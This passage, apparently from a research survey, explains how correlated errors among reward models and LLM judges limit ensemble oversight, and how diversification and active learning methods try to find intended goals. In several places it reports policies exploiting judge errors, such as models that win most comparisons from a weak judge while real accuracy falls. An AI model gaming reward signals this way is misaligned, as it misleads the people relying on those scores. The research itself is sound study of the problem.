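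The square root of log K grows slowly, so going from 10 candidates to 10,000 only doubles it. But adding correlated judges doesn't reduce the bound much. If r = 0.5 and v equals the variance of the average error, the bound for four judges and 40 candidates is the same as for one judge and 10 candidates. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the bound reaches that level at 100 candidates.

The proof assumes that large errors are no more likely than under a bell curve with variance v. Training a policy can break this assumption, because the policy may keep moving towards answers that the judges score inaccurately.

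### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured the errors of four reward models from three model families. On answers from two small language models, the four reward models were equivalent to 1.56 and 1.49 independent ones. The true quality of the answers was unknown, so the researchers used scores from a separate reward model as the reference. Any random error in those scores shifts the apparent errors of all four reward models by the same amount, which makes it indistinguishable from an error they share. The true figures may therefore be higher.

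Another test avoided this problem by using school maths questions, whose answers can be checked. Five reward models scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 questions. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score, instead of the highest score from a single model, raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the models overrated the chosen answers.

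The researchers compared the mean with five other rules, including the minimum, a penalty for disagreement, and weights based on how the judges' errors varied together. Using the mean gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. The other rules gave one for 7.5% to 10.8%, and none was reliably better or worse than the mean.

These tests were too small to rule out a useful difference between the rules. The language model that wrote the maths answers had 360 million parameters and was right about 3% of the time, so only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The largest judge had 7 billion parameters, and the comparison of rules covered one task and one answer-writing model.

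### Correlated errors across language models

Models from different companies might make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect more agreement than random choice would produce. But pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers than other pairs did, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

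Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models. They compared each model only with models from other developers, using the measure

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so κ is zero for independent models and higher for models that make similar mistakes. More capable models had higher κ, and question difficulty explained little of this. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why the mistakes become more alike.

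When models judged each other's answers, all nine judges in the study also favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

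*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the effective-number formula to measure how much such correlations reduce a panel's effective size. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A panel with that correlation could not be equivalent to more than 2.6, however many models it had.

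The panel's majority vote matched the most common human label for 72.0% of pairs, while the best single judge reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Keeping only one judge per model family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct labels.

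Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the errors that judges appear to share may be reasonable minority opinions. But the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the human data, and these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three datasets.

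Other tasks give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while typical correlations between human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3.

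Choosing models from different families reduces these correlations, but may not prevent many joint mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, this happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

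The first term would remain even if the errors were independent. The researchers read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, the rate was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs.

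The average correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often an entire panel fails. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all questions, no two judges' errors are correlated, and the questions fall into four equal groups. If all three judges are wrong on the first group and only one judge, a different one each time, is wrong on each of the other groups, they all fail together on 25% of questions. If no judge is wrong on the first group and a different pair is wrong on each of the others, they never all fail together.

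Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, from leading systems to small ones, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). No voting rule could have solved these problems, because none of the models gave a correct answer. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

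These studies could count errors because they had correct answers or human labels to compare with. Mistakes about what people want might be more or less correlated than mistakes about maths or grammar.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

To detect a shared error, developers need a measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to those of the judges. Correct answers to maths problems and tests that run a program's code are good examples. Another reward model is less reliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which was in their ensembles. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have ranked the open-ended answers poorly.

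Two imperfect measures can still be useful if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The researchers calculate the ensemble's error against each measure separately, then take the covariance of the two. The measures' random errors cancel on average, leaving the variance of the ensemble's own error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy measure gave estimates as high as 1.63, while two measures gave about 0.62. The errors of two reward models trained on the same data would not be independent. With 80 pairs of maths answers, Afrin and Shihab's guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

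Contradictions can sometimes reveal that models share an error, even when the correct answers aren't known. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they must share at least one error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and this check misses the error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead sends a panel's riskier approvals of factual claims to be checked against outside sources.

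Questions about what people want rarely have a reference answer or a logical test, so the outside evidence usually has to come from people. They need to judge the answers the trained policy now gives, because the original comparisons may contain nothing similar. Their judgments should also be free of the bias that misled the reward models. The carer who served fish would learn nothing from seeing more clean plates, but she could find out whether the old man prefers fish by letting him choose between it and another dish.

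## Can a learner be made to find hypotheses that differ in meaning?

An ensemble protects against a proxy only if at least one member has learned something other than the proxy. Developers usually start each member from a different random seed to make them differ, but the members still tend to learn the same easy rule (simplicity bias).

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out that many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain doctors use to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on patients who don't have one yet, the people it was meant to help.

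The researchers also tested how much training from different random seeds helps, using Waterbirds, a set of images that place photographed birds on separate backgrounds. In their harder version, every water bird in the training images appears over water and every land bird over land, so the bird and the background predict the label equally well. The test images include all four combinations, and the score is the model's accuracy on its worst combination. An ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using some labelled test images to choose the better network raised the score only to 36.0%, so the two networks performed about equally.

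### Training heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several heads and penalises them for being too alike. Suppose the labelled images show cows on grass and camels on sand. A head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds would both label all of them correctly. DivDis also uses unlabelled images from the new setting, which include cows on sand and camels on grass. The two heads give different answers on these, so the learner can tell them apart before anyone labels the new images.

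Training minimises the sum of three terms:

Σ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ Reg(fᵢ).

CE is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers on the labelled images, so every head has to fit them. MI is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled images:

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of images that head i labels a and head j labels b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone. Mutual information is zero when one head's answers give no information about the other's. Reg penalises a head whose mix of labels on the new images is far from an expected mix, which developers can usually copy from the labelled data. The weights of these two terms are λ₁ and λ₂.

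It might seem simpler to reward the heads for giving opposite answers. But a head that reverses every answer of the background head still relies only on the background. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common among the unlabelled images, and one head has already learned to recognise the background. A second head could behave in several ways:

| Second head's answers | Agreement with the background head | Mutual information |
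|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 100% | 0.69 |
| Reverse the background head's answers | 0% | 0.69 |
| Follow the animal | 50% | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 |

The penalty is equally high for copying and for reversing, because in both cases one head's label determines the other's. It is zero for the head that follows the animal, but also for a head that labels every new image "cow", which the Reg term is meant to rule out.

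In the second stage, the learner ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree about them, asks a person to label the top-ranked ones, and keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly. One picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to distinguish a head that classifies by animal from one that classifies by background.

Labelling random images also works, but takes more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that

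m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. If this gap is 50 percentage points, a 95% chance of success takes 36 labels with two heads and 54 with twenty. It is therefore cheap to add hypotheses at this stage, as long as one of them is clearly better than the rest.

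### How well DivDis worked

On the harder version of Waterbirds, DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for the ensemble that had the same help in choosing a member. With 4 labelled images from the new setting, DivDis also outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. One added the labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's final layer. However, DivDis also had the unlabelled images, which the fine-tuning methods did not use.

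In the original Waterbirds data, 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. When the researchers chose each method's settings by its average accuracy, DivDis scored 81.0% and the best of three rival methods scored 62.5%. When they could choose settings by accuracy on the worst combination, DivDis scored 85.6% and the best rival 86.7%. DivDis therefore had an advantage when the researchers didn't use information about which combinations were causing trouble. A developer who doesn't know that a model has learned a proxy also lacks that information.

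The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays. The classifier ranked a random patient with a collapsed lung but no drain above a random patient without a collapsed lung 71.7% of the time after ordinary training and 73.7% of the time after DivDis. The researchers had also chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed drains, which they could do only because earlier work had identified drains as the shortcut.

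### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, treats this as a general problem with concepts. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, uses the example of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart or replace it. A police robot trained on the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients.

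Most concepts refer to a collection of features that normally occur together. Franklin and colleagues use the term model splintering for what happens when the world changes and those features stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. If the concept is a goal or a reward function, they call this process value extrapolation.

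In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a small version of the problem. An AI earns rewards for images labelled "happy". In its training images, smiling people always have the word "happy" written across them, and people who aren't smiling have "sad". Later the AI can change the text and produce a miserable face with "happy" written on it. Armstrong wants the AI to notice at this point that its reward could have referred to either the face or the text, and to keep both as hypotheses.

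In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tested this by recreating an old story about a military image classifier that was supposed to find tanks but learned to recognise the weather. A classifier trained on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days learned to use brightness. When they added unlabelled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and weather, their algorithm found a second hypothesis that also fitted the labels. A person could tell which hypothesis was about tanks from just the two pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most.

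A learner that can't ask may still be able to satisfy several candidate rewards at once. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the rewards instead of the rewards themselves. Suppose an AI can produce either 10 units of one possible good and none of the other, or 5 units of each. Both plans total 10, so a plain sum ranks them equally. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a sum of logarithms strongly favours 5 of each.

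This fails if the candidates are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines an AI that has learned to keep his bank balance high. Under one candidate, the balance should always be high. Under another, it should be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both fit all the evidence so far, but no plan satisfies both after that point. Armstrong replies that the AI should ignore sudden reversals unless people's behaviour hints at them, and describes the sum of logarithms as a placeholder for a fuller method. He also accepts that people use their own judgment to decide which changes are relevant, which raises the question of whether extending a concept already requires values.

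### The ACE agent in CoinRun

Armstrong and his colleagues tested concept extrapolation on the game CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). *CoinRun* reports that they first trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. For the reward hypotheses, they gave ACE examples of rewarded and unrewarded moments of play, each represented by the last two images from the game and a grey bar showing the agent's action.

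The agent then explored 50 levels in which the coin was placed randomly and the game gave no rewards. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level, at most 2,500 in all. ACE compared these images with the earlier examples and produced two reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

One ACE agent, the "prudent" one, maximised the average of the two hypotheses. For the other, a person would look at two images, each scoring highly under one hypothesis, and pick the one that showed success. This second agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels.

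| Agent | Additional information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Unlabelled images | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with human choice | Unlabelled images and one choice between two images | 71.70% |

The standard agent was 3.63 points better than random moves to the right, and the ACE agent with a human choice was 16.20 points better. On one level, the ACE agent jumped over the coin and then turned back to get it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

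The prudent agent behaved like an agent with a single reward function, as any agent that averages fixed hypotheses does. Averaging still helped because the game's two goals are compatible. An agent can pick up the coin on its way to the right, whereas the robot in the study could not both keep the old papers and throw them away.

*CoinRun* describes the result as using "no new reward information in the new environment", meaning that the agent got no feedback on whether it had succeeded on levels with a randomly placed coin. ACE still needed images from those levels, which showed that the coin and the right-hand end could be in different places, to separate the two. The person's choice also provided one bit of information about the reward, which only the prudent agent did without.

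The best agent also practised on levels of the new kind, which the standard agent didn't. This was only 1/2,000 as much training as it had already had, but the paper includes no agent that had the same practice while pursuing the wrong goal. The ACE agent still failed 28% of levels. We can't tell how many it failed because its reward function was still inaccurate and how many because the levels were hard, since the paper doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on the new levels.

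ACE was proprietary at the time, and *CoinRun* doesn't explain how ACE finds its hypotheses. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) present a method, also called ACE, for cases where a shortcut matches the labels perfectly. They point out that most earlier work on shortcuts assumed that a few labelled examples would break the pattern, like the 2% of CoinRun training levels with randomly placed coins.

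### What the new examples must contain

Both DivDis and ACE need unlabelled examples in which the features predict different labels. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much the proportion of such examples matters. They measured the share of unlabelled examples in which the shortcut still gives the right answer, which they call the spurious ratio. If all the new images show cows on grass or camels on sand, the ratio is 1 and no method can separate the animal from the background. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the ratio is 0.5, and if every cow is on sand and every camel on grass, it is 0.

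DivDis works best at a ratio of 0.5, when half the new images show the usual pairings. It trains heads to be independent, and independent heads with two equally common labels agree half the time. *Agree to Disagree* introduces a rival method, D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on the new data. D-BAT works best at a ratio of 0, when every new image shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, because reversing the background model's answers then gives exactly the right labels. When half the new images show the usual pairings, D-BAT trains the second model to get those images wrong. In experiments on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, both methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the ratio moved away from each method's best value.

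A developer usually can't check the ratio in advance, because that requires knowing what the shortcut is. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two kinds of penalty accordingly. Collecting the examples may also be difficult. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) notes that training models to disagree on supplied new examples takes a lot of computation.

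The new examples also determine which features the learner can separate. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images of one handwritten digit above another, either both 0 or both 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so the images contain hundreds of features. If the learner later sees a 0 above a 1, it can separate the top from the bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it will separate the halves instead. Armstrong thinks the smiling-faces task has only two answers because of a human judgment about which features matter.

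### Why more hypotheses don't guarantee the right one

Benoit and colleagues show that training more heads isn't enough by itself to ensure that a learner finds the intended concept. With two possible labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label 100 new images, and a flexible enough network could produce any of them while still fitting the training data. The researchers prove that 199 hypotheses could disagree with one another on at least half of the 100 images without any of them being right about more than half. These hypotheses would be very diverse, but almost all of them would be meaningless to a person.

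DivDis finds useful hypotheses anyway because networks learn some patterns more readily than others. This simplicity bias leads every member of an ordinary ensemble to classify by the background, but it also makes the next head in DivDis more likely to classify by the animal than to learn an arbitrary labelling. The method therefore depends on the intended concept being among the patterns that the network learns easily, and this varies with the network's design and earlier training. On Waterbirds and on a set of photographs of household and office items, Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best network with the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, was a poor guide to which network would work.

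Increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five did not narrow this gap. With D-BAT and the second-best network, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination was 57.1% whether there were two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few. These figures are for the best hypothesis in each set, so they don't account for the chance of picking a worse one.

The best network can also change with the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and gave D-BAT two different sets of unlabelled images. A simple network scored 89.2% with the first set and 55.4% with the second, while ResNet18, a network designed for images, scored 56.7% and 77.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so each network did only slightly better than chance with one of the sets.

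Having too few heads can also be a problem. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. For each picture, they measured how well the best head could classify by that picture alone.

| Picture | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
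| Item of clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph from the CIFAR collection | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every picture, but they mostly failed to learn to classify the photograph, which was the hardest. If the photograph had been what people meant, even a perfect answer to the learner's question would have selected a head barely better than guessing. People's values may be closer in difficulty to the photograph than to the digit. An answer's length is much easier to learn than its honesty, and a learner could find several heads that measure length, formatting and tone before it finds one that measures honesty.

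### Reweighting a reward model for one person

In *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) create the heads without unlabelled examples. They train a reward model with many heads on preferences collected from many people, then use a few labelled comparisons to find the heads that suit a particular user or task. One of their datasets contains questions with answers written for five levels of education. A child and an expert may prefer different answers to the same question, so no single ranking suits both.

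To keep the heads different, the method, called HyRe, adds the output of a fixed random network to each one. Training makes the heads agree on the examples they have seen but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. One hundred heads add only 550,000 parameters to a model with 2 billion. HyRe starts by giving all heads the same weight, then changes the weights to

wₖ = e^(−Lₖ) / Σ e^(−Lᵢ),

where Lₖ is the number of mistakes that head k makes on the new comparisons. After five comparisons, a head with no mistakes has about 20 times the weight of a head with three. The rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, but a count of mistakes replaces the probability of the person's choices, so one very surprising choice can't dominate the result. Nothing needs retraining, and the developers can also let the model choose which comparisons to ask about.

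Lee and colleagues tested two reward models on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests. These are the scores with different numbers of labelled comparisons for each test:

| Version | Older reward model | Newer reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| Reweighted, 1 comparison | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| Reweighted, 5 comparisons | 86.4% | 88.5% |
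| Reweighted, 10 comparisons | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Best single head for each test | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With the newer model, one comparison gave a slightly worse result than equal weights, and five only matched the original model's result. The last row shows that the ensemble contained better heads than ten comparisons could identify, but the researchers needed the test answers to find them.

The heads also represented some real conflict between standards. A reward model fine-tuned only on helpfulness judged 73.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 32.6% of harmlessness comparisons correctly, and one fine-tuned on harmlessness had nearly the reverse results. The equally weighted ensemble scored 66.3% on helpfulness and 50.9% on harmlessness. Reweighting the heads raised these scores to at most 68.4% and 57.7%, still far below what fine-tuning achieved.

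Unlike DivDis, HyRe doesn't train its heads to disagree, and more disagreement would not necessarily improve it. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trained ensembles on labels from annotators who disagreed, and compared preserving differences between ensemble members with suppressing them. Which worked better depended on how the annotators disagreed.

Reweighting helps most when labels are scarce and the training data leaves the new task ambiguous. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, reweighting did better than fine-tuning when 4 or 8 labelled examples were available, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew towards 32. On four other datasets with natural distribution shifts, reweighting gave no improvement over equal weights. Unlike fine-tuning, it can't change what a head has learned and can only mix the existing heads.

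## Does asking people lead the system to the right hypothesis?

Once a system has several hypotheses, it can narrow them down by finding a case on which they disagree, asking a person about it, updating the probabilities and repeating the process. DivDis needed only a few labels to choose between its heads in this way. Researchers call this active learning, and its main attraction is that it can reduce the number of human judgments needed, which take a lot of time. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, amount to over four years of full-time work.

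### What a question is worth

Expected information gain measures how much the answer to a question would reduce a system's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the possibilities. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. If each hypothesis predicts how a person will answer, the expected gain is

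H(average prediction) − average H(each hypothesis's prediction).

The entropy of the average prediction measures how unsure the system is about the answer. Some of that uncertainty comes from people's unreliability and would remain even if the system had identified the right hypothesis, so the formula subtracts it.

Suppose a system in CoinRun assigns 50% probability each to "get the coin" and "go right", and can ask a person which of two clips is better.

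| Clips to compare | Prediction of "get the coin" | Prediction of "go right" | Entropy of the answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the left: running left or running right | 88% prefer left | 12% prefer left | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Coin on the right: running right or standing still | 98% prefer running | 98% prefer running | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| Coin on the right: two equally fast runs | 50% prefer either | 50% prefer either | 1 bit | 0 |

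When the coin is on the left, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each hypothesis's prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the gain is 0.47 bits. The person's choice between the two equally fast runs is just as hard to predict, but the system would learn nothing from the answer, because under both hypotheses the person chooses at random. A system that asks the questions whose answers are hardest to predict can therefore waste them on ties.

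Many systems use a simpler measure, the variance of the predicted probability across an ensemble. In the table, this variance is about 0.14 for the level with the coin on the left and zero for the other levels.

### Early experiments

According to Gleave and Irving, Christiano and colleagues' method of choosing clips by disagreement reduced the feedback needed in around three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks, but the benefit varied greatly between tasks.

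In active inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2018, the designer compares reward functions instead of clips. The lava-avoiding robot had learned from the one reward function that Alice wrote. Here, each choice she makes between reward functions is further evidence about what she wants. Suppose that on the training map one candidate produces a route with eight steps on dirt and one on grass, while another produces twelve steps on dirt and none on grass. If Alice picks the second, she probably considers one step on grass worse than four extra steps on dirt. As before, the robot learns nothing about lava if neither route crosses it.

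Gleave and Irving tested active learning on language reward models, using real human comparisons of summaries. Their system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 answers. The researchers tried three ways of choosing:

- the comparison whose outcome was hardest to predict
- the one on which the ensemble's predictions varied most
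- the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest

None of these did significantly better than picking comparisons at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether the ensemble disagreed more where it was more wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar because all of them started from one pretrained model. They also note that a fixed collection of comparisons may contain few informative ones, and that random selection may be unusually effective for summaries.

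### Why later results were better

Two years later, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported large gains from choosing which answers to compare. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 answers, and the system chose two of them. The most successful rule for choosing them was double Thompson sampling. The system picks one of ten reward heads at random and takes the answer that head scores highest. It picks the second answer the same way, drawing again if it matches the first, so both answers have some chance of being the best. This rule needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the quality that random pairs reached after 30,000.

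Sharing a pretrained model cannot fully explain the earlier failure, because these ten heads shared one too, and training never changed it. A more likely reason is that training held the heads near their different random starting points, while Gleave and Irving relied on random final layers and different samples of the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. The ensemble predicted single choices about as well as an ordinary reward model, but predicted two choices jointly much better. Joint prediction is a useful test because a system that is wrong about one answer is probably wrong about similar ones.

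The system also had many more chances to find an informative comparison, because it could choose from the 4,950 possible pairs of a hundred answers rather than from 16 existing pairs. The researchers measured success by the quality of the answer their reward model ranked highest, whereas Gleave and Irving measured accuracy over a whole test set. Comparing likely winners head-to-head helps more with finding good answers than with ranking mediocre ones.

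Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested a rule that tried to maximise information by choosing the pair of answers with the highest variance. It did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of answers already known to be poor. The robot in the study would waste a question in the same way if it asked whether its owner wanted space or tidiness.

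In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used the variance rule again, with 100 heads and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. When asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the model produced several answers. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second comparison could teach the system much, because the answers in the first pair mean the same thing.

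With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched conventional training on 200,000. But it also updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, while conventional training first collected all the choices, using answers from the original model. A version that updated in the same way but asked about random pairs also did much better than conventional training, so better questions explain only part of the tenfold gain. The continual updates may also explain why the variance rule worked better here, since the candidate answers came from an improving policy. Asghari and colleagues extend the fitted curves to project a thousandfold gain at a million choices.

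Both studies simulated human raters with reward models that were built on larger Gemini models and answered according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The system's model of how people answer therefore had the right form by design, an advantage that a system learning from real people would lack.

### When random questions are enough

Actively choosing which comparisons to ask about doesn't always help, even with recent models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Automated judges, including three versions of GPT-5, supplied the answers. Choosing comparisons actively rather than at random barely increased how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long.

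Oh and colleagues' selection rule differs from information gain, however. It picked the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in score. A large difference means the model already strongly favors one answer, so the judge's reply will probably match its prediction. The rule also used only one model, so it could not measure disagreement between hypotheses. The result is evidence against one common form of active learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs of a modern model's own answers are already varied enough to learn from.

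Active selection did help when training was fragile. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from a judge called Beaver, random selection lowered its accuracy on general tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, and the results varied enormously between runs. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed.

### Inferring a goal while helping

A system can also learn by watching what people do while it works alongside them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it, while the assistant has to work out the plan from the person's actions. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work of this kind. A neural network predicts the probability of each type of block at each position, so the assistant doesn't have to list every plan.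 The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions to decide what to do.

A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1 point. Placing a block that has a 60% chance of being correct therefore gains an expected 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points immediately, and the person's reaction provides further evidence. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others without having asked a question.

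With a simulated person, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0.

These results depended on a good model of human behavior. One candidate model, which approximated Boltzmann rationality, completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. It also predicted their individual actions poorly. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of recorded human play. The task was also unusually clear because each player had an exact plan to follow, which people who ask a chatbot for help often lack.

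### Questions that the system never asks

A system that asks where its hypotheses disagree will not ask about a mistake they all share. Afrin and Shihab proved that disagreement cannot reveal such errors, and the same limit applies to information gain. Suppose five reward models all predict that 90% of people will prefer a list to ordinary prose, when only half would. The expected information gain from asking is zero, so the system asks about other things and never discovers the error.

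Random questions would eventually uncover it. If 8% of a chatbot's answers are lists, as in the preference data that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, about 15 of every 100 random pairs will contain one list and one ordinary answer. This is a reason to keep some random questions even when active selection saves labels. These questions need to cover the policy's current answers, because the policy may have moved far from the original data.

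### Answers that people cannot give

Asking also fails if the person doesn't know the answer. The owner of the old papers may have forgotten what is in the box, so "throw it away" may be poor evidence about whether she would want to keep the contents. Unreliable answers slow learning too. In the CoinRun example, if the two hypotheses predicted "left" with probabilities of 60% and 40% instead of 88% and 12%, the expected gain would fall from 0.47 bits to about 0.03, so the system would need roughly 16 times as many questions.

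More questions don't help if people make consistent mistakes. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The labellers were in a hurry and took copying as an easy sign of accuracy. Automated judges can mislead a system in the same way. Some of the models that Oh and colleagues trained with a weak judge won over 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10 points.

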